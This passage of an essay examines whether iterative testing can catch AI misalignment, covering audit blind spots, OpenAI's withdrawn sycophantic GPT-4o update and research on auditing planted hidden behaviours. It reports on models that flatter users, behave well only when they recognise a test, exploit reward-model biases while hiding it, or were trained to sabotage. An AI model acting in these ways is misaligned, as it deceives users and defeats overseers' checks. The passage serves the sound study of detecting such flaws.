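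An AI could warn people about such dangers, but they might be unable to judge whether the warning is true. Wentworth compares these people to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one AI tells the lord that the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

One commenter objected that Wentworth treats trial and error as either working or failing. If it works to varying degrees, the commenter argued, training on human feedback could fix enough problems to turn a failure into a success, even if it hides others. Wentworth replied that such in-between cases are rare, and put the probability that trial and error will fail to align human-level AI close to 1. His examples show several ways it could fail, but they don't justify that much confidence.

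Max Harms, who defended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* against Collier, also thinks Wentworth is too certain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, he considers whether very careful developers could start with an AI that mostly accepts human correction and gradually make it fully reliable. He gives them a 75% chance of surviving sudden jumps in capability, 50% for deception and 30% for confusion about what they want from the system, which multiply to about 11%. Harms says he is thinking out loud with these figures. He considers the attempt reckless and agrees with Wentworth that it probably wouldn't work.

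### The flaws nobody has found

The known cases are also subject to a selection effect, since a failure is recorded only after someone detects it. People have, by definition, found every known flaw, and that would be true even if most flaws had gone undetected.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 AI systems each have one serious flaw, and three different audits examine every system. Each audit catches 60% of the flaws, and a flaw that escapes one audit is no more likely than any other to escape the next. The number left is

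$$100\times 0.4^3\approx 6$$

Now suppose that 20 of the flaws are invisible to all three audits, and that each audit catches 60% of the other 80. The number left is

$$20+80\times 0.4^3\approx 25$$

The auditors couldn't detect the difference by comparing their results. In the second case, each audit finds 48 flaws, and any two audits share about 29. A standard way to estimate a total from two overlapping lists is to multiply their lengths and divide by the overlap, which here gives about 80. The auditors would conclude that about five flaws remained, when the true number was about 25.

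More audits of the same kind would hardly help. A fourth would only reduce the 25 remaining flaws to about 22, whereas a new kind of audit that caught 60% of them would leave about 10. The chest-drain shortcut is a real example of a shared blind spot, because tests at any number of outside hospitals can miss it.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A more recent example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

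Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for it, and the company had not told the expert testers to look for it. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

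OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together made the model more sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B tests also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. If users tend to approve of flattery, those ratings would encourage it in training and then make the flattering model look better in the test. The A/B tests were therefore a poor check for flattery, much like a test set that contains the same misleading cue as the training data.

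OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release, even when measured results looked good.

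Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, which supports the view that this was an ordinary engineering fault. But OpenAI fixed it quickly partly because the flattery was easy to recognise and the company still had an earlier version to restore. Its pre-release checks had failed, and it recognised the problem only after the update had reached the public.

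### What people need in order to notice

The people who found earlier failures could all judge the system's output without relying on the measure it was trained on. The outside researchers who examined the health-risk score had records of patients' illnesses. The developers of the pneumonia models could ask doctors whether asthma was really protective. ChatGPT's users didn't need any special knowledge to notice that it was praising bad ideas.

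These checks become harder when people can't easily judge the work, as with the uncheckable scientific papers Dung imagines. In his reply to Harms, Wentworth argues that commercial pressure corrects faults only if enough customers can recognise them. He thinks people in fields without feedback of this kind mostly make no progress or end up faking progress.

Outside researchers would have similar difficulty, although they could test the system on problems with known answers. It might do well on those but badly on the problems people needed it for. Some results would become clear in practice, but this could take decades, as it did with leaded petrol.

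Other checks would remain, because people can often recognise bad conduct without understanding the work. An auditor who can't follow an AI's research may still notice that it has tried to switch off its monitoring. Rival developers can also test each other's models from the outside, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in early summer 2025, when each ran its own misalignment tests on the other's public models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

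Anthropic has also tested its own auditing process. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained these three models to hide the sabotage.

### Faults that disappear during a test

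Some recent language models behave differently when they recognise a test, which classifiers that relied on shortcuts never did. The pneumonia detector's only input was the X-ray, so it gave the same image the same score whether a doctor or a researcher submitted it. Its training also did not reward it for telling the two apart. Once researchers had an image that exposed the shortcut, they could reproduce the error whenever they liked.

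A language model's input often contains much more information about its situation. Its instructions may mention a review, or the task may look artificial. If the model has learned to behave well under those conditions, testers can try thousands of different questions and still get reassuring answers. This is one way a flaw like the 20 in the invented example could be invisible to every audit.

Safety training that uses only recognisable test questions could teach a model to behave well on those questions and nowhere else, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. This would itself be a kind of shortcut, but it would have the same effect on detection as deliberate deception. Garfinkel's expectation that people will catch early deceptions depends on some of them failing, and models that have learned to recognise tests may fail less often when people are looking.

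### Better tools for finding hidden flaws

Sceptics can reply that detection methods are improving too. Researchers measure this by planting flaws in models and counting how many auditors find. This avoids the selection effect because the researchers know how many flaws they planted.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

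The agent found the flaw in 35.5% of investigations when it could only converse with the model. The best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent sometimes found different flaws with different tools, so using several could help. But on the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. These models had learned their flaws from example conversations and had undergone the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

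*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that trains models to report their own flaws. The researchers made hundreds of copies of a language model and taught each one a known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on that made the copies describe what they had learned, and attached it to models it had not been trained on. With it, the agent found the flaw in 59% of investigations on Sheshadri and colleagues' models. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%, which suggests that the improvement may be much smaller. The add-on also got 50 of the 56 models to describe their flaw correctly at least once, although an auditor would still have to separate the correct descriptions from false ones.

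Another of their tests, which is closer to the fear about proxies, used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model and to hide this. With the add-on, the model admitted to 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model, the aim behind all of them. Auditors who corrected the 16 behaviours one by one could have left that aim in place.

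Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave, for example by leaving out an obvious danger, only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. Ten existing methods of provoking the bad behaviour could not distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, letting only about 5% of the trainable parameters change. The flawed models picked up the behaviour more strongly than the clean ones, presumably because they had already learned it.

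This method can expose a flaw without the auditor knowing what triggers it, so it is promising for auditing models that can detect tests. But the auditor must still suspect roughly what the bad behaviour is, and Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, because narrow training changes a model in a small and recognisable way.

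Methods for fixing flaws may improve faster than methods for finding them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception, and that their best method worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. The agents could measure their progress on existing safety benchmarks, but researchers can't build a benchmark for a flaw that nobody has thought of.
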